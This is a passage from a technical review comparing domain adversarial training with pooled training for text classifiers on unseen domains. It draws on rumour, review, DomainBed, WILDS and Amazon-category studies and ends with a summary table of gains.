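| BERT, adversary at layer 4 | 90.8 | 62.8 |
| BERT, adversary at layer 12 | 90.6 | 62.5 |

These scores are averages over five seeds for DistilBERT and three for BERT, reported without their spread. Seven of the eight adversarial scores are below pooled training, but most of the differences are small enough to be noise. On Ferguson, the hardest event, DistilBERT scored 44.7 with pooled training and 43.2 and 42.0 with adversarial training, so the adversary didn't help on the worst domain either.

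On validation tweets, the adversary raised DistilBERT's score from 82.4 to 83.3 or 83.4, but it lowered the score on the held-out events. A team that relied on the validation scores would therefore have chosen the method that did worse on unseen events.

A simpler use of domain labels worked better on rumours. Wright and Augenstein trained a separate model for each source domain and averaged their predictions with those of a shared model. The best version, which had no adversary, scored 64.1 on rumours and 89.9 on reviews. But it had four or five times as many parameters, so a fair comparison would need a pooled model of similar size or an average of several pooled models.

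They cite an earlier study of negation in clinical notes that reached a similar conclusion, with plain BERT doing better than BERT with an adversary. Their experiments appear again as a chapter of Wright's doctoral thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*. The thesis is dated 2025 online, but Wright completed it in December 2022, so it shouldn't count as a recent replication.

### DomainBed and WILDS

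*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many methods on DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets. Every method got the same number of randomly chosen hyperparameter settings and the same rules for selecting among them, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole search three times.

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using only the training domains, pooled training averaged 66.6 per cent accuracy on held-out domains and the domain adversary averaged 66.1. On PACS, where Sicilia and colleagues found that an adversary added about two points, the adversary scored 83.6 per cent and pooled training 85.5. No method beat pooled training by more than a point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

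DomainBed contains no text, so it can't establish how well domain adversarial training works for language models on unseen domains. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2020, includes two text classification tasks. In its Amazon task, each reviewer is a domain, and none of the test reviewers appear in the training data. The main score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which is close to a worst-domain score.

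The original WILDS experiments tested CORAL, which directly aligns the averages and covariances of the representations, but not a domain adversary. CORAL did no better than pooled training on the Amazon task. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled data and a domain adversary in a 2021 extension. Even with unlabelled reviews from the test reviewers, the adversary scored about 53 per cent, compared with about 54 per cent for ordinary training.

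The other text task, CivilComments, measures accuracy on toxic and harmless comments that mention different social groups. All of these groups also appear in the training data, so it isn't a test of unseen domains. In the original experiments, the most effective method gave more weight to whichever group had the highest loss, and raised worst-group accuracy from 56 to 70 per cent. This fits the later finding on provenance shift, where balancing the data helped more than using an adversary.

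### Results from 2025 and 2026

Lepekhin, Sharoff and Makarov (2026), in *Adversarial Training and Contrastive Loss*, varied how much of the test domain was in the training data. They used multilingual BERT to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews in 24 product categories. In the main experiment, 75 per cent of the training reviews came from one main category and 25 per cent from a second, and all of them had ratings. They tested on the second category and on a third that was absent from training. They made the shifts severe by choosing, for each main category, the two test categories on which an ordinary model lost the most accuracy.

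The adversary improved agreement with the true ratings for 15 of the 24 main categories. If each category were equally likely to improve or worsen, at least 15 would improve about 15 per cent of the time. Lepekhin and colleagues also compared values of λ using results on the test categories, which would favour the adversary.

A more careful experiment used books as the main category and ten random seeds. The adversary gave a statistically significant improvement (p < 0.04) when books made up 67, 70 or 80 per cent of the training data, but not at 90 per cent or more. Lepekhin and colleagues suggest that at those higher proportions the domain classifier learned to predict "books" for every input. Batches with equal numbers of examples from each category would prevent that, but they do not report trying them.

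They conclude that the adversary performs about the same as ordinary BERT, or slightly worse, on a topic entirely absent from training. The significant gains came from having some labelled reviews of the test category, which is an easier problem than domain adaptation or domain generalisation.

A *contrastive loss*, which pulls the representations of selected examples together, worked better. The examples were reviews with similar ratings from different categories, so the model learned to ignore the category without a domain classifier. This improved the results for 19 of the 24 categories.

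Choi and Ko (2025), in *Robust fine-tuning for low-resource NLP*, also combine adversarial learning with a method based on distances between examples. They aim to stop pretrained models from overfitting to domain features when training data are scarce. In the abstract, they claim "promising improvements" outside the training distribution and similar performance within it, but give no figures.

Work on larger models has mostly tested adaptation, in which the model trains on unlabelled text from the target domain. PRADA and DIAL both did this with an adversary, on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B respectively. Lepekhin and colleagues included Llama 3.2 3B in a separate comparison of ways to predict an author's level of education, but only prompted it, without adversarial training.

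BERT-Large, with about 340 million parameters, is the largest language model in these studies that was trained with a domain adversary and tested on fully hidden datasets. It was used in the 2019 competition. If studies that used unlabelled target data are included, the largest is Llama 3 8B. None of the studies tests a frontier model, so claiming that domain adversarial training makes such a model robust to unseen domains would mean extrapolating from much smaller models, on which the gains were small.

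### Why the gains are small

Wright and Augenstein suggest that large pretrained models are already fairly robust across domains, which leaves little for adversarial training to improve. The competition results fit this explanation, since the gain fell from 1.9 points on BERT-Base to 0.4 on BERT-Large. The Amazon results fit it too. DistilBERT scored 91.7 per cent on validation reviews and 89.5 per cent on held-out product types, so even a perfect adversary might have added only about 2 points.

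Pretraining doesn't explain the results on rumours. DistilBERT scored 82.4 on validation tweets and 62.3 on held-out events, which left plenty of room for improvement, but adding the adversary didn't help. Pretraining also can't explain why the adversary added only 0.1 points to the language-identification network's score, because that network started from random weights.

Pretraining also makes it harder to say which domains are unseen. BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and several of the competition's test datasets use passages from Wikipedia, so the model may have seen those passages before, though not the questions. The problem is worse for models pretrained on large parts of the public web. The safest test data for those models are private texts or texts written after pretraining ended.

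Poorly tuned baselines can account for some of the published gains. DomainBed is good evidence of this for images, and QAGAN is a likely example for text, because its baseline lacked the new output layer. Poor tuning can also hide a real benefit. Wright and Augenstein searched for good training settings once and used them for every model. Their adversary weight was 0.003, in line with earlier work. Their results are good evidence against that weight but weaker evidence against the method.

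Choosing settings on target data would have a similar effect on published gains. It probably contributed to QAGAN's gains, since Shrivastava and Wang compared many versions of their model on fewer than 400 questions. It doesn't explain the competition result on BERT-Base, because the adversary also helped on the six hidden datasets.

Label shift may explain some of the losses. Marzinotto and colleagues expect an adversary to help most when the inputs differ between domains but the label frequencies are similar. In the rumour data, 22 per cent of the tweets about the attack on *Charlie Hebdo* are rumours, compared with 53 per cent of those about a shooting in Ottawa. With a fully domain-invariant representation, the error rates on these two events would sum to at least 31 percentage points. But label shift can't be the whole explanation, because the Amazon reviews that Wright and Augenstein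 used are balanced and the adversary made almost no difference there.

Limits in the training signal would explain more of the evidence, since an unseen domain may differ from the sources in ways that adversarial training never targeted. In the language-identification experiment, accuracy fell most on the texts about medicines, which Li and colleagues describe as unlike any of the training sources. Lepekhin and colleagues found gains when the test category made up a fifth to a third of the training data and none when it was absent. This is also what we would expect from the theory, whose guarantees weaken as the unseen domain moves away from mixtures of the sources.

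This would also explain why results vary so much between test domains. An adversary may help when a new domain differs from the sources in the same ways that the sources differ from one another, as short messages perhaps did in the language-identification test. A team can't check this for a domain it has no data from, but it can hold out each source in turn and see how often the adversary helps.

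### The results side by side

Except where noted, the table shows the change in average score, in points, from adding an adversary to pooled training. "Variance" means the spread between repeated runs.

| Study and task | Model | Target data seen | Gain over pooled training | Variance reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, language identification | Convolutional network | None | +0.1; +2.2 with private encoders | No |
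| Li and colleagues, reviews | Convolutional network | None | −0.1; +0.5 with private encoders | No |
| Marzinotto and colleagues, French parsing | Recurrent network | None | +1.5 | No |
| Marzinotto and colleagues, English parsing | Recurrent network | None | +0.6 | No |
| Lee and colleagues, question answering | BERT-Base | Labelled samples from 6 of 12 datasets, to choose the model | +1.9 | No |
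| Lee and colleagues, question answering | BERT-Large | Labelled samples from 6 of 12 datasets | +0.4 | No |
| Shrivastava and Wang, small validation sets | DistilBERT | Labelled, to compare versions | −1.7 to −1.3; +1.1 with a new output layer | No |
| Wright and Augenstein, reviews | DistilBERT and BERT | Unlabelled | −0.4 to +0.1 | No, only averages |
| Wright and Augenstein, rumours | DistilBERT and BERT | Unlabelled | −0.9 to −0.5 | No, only averages |
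| DomainBed, images | Mostly ResNet-50 | None | −0.5 | Yes |
| WILDS extension, Amazon reviewers | DistilBERT | Unlabelled | About −1, at the 10th percentile | Yes |
| Lepekhin and colleagues, topic partly in training | Multilingual BERT | Labelled, 20 to 33% of training data | Significant gain with books as the main category | Yes |
| Lepekhin and colleagues, topic absent | Multilingual BERT | No training data | None, or a slight loss | No |
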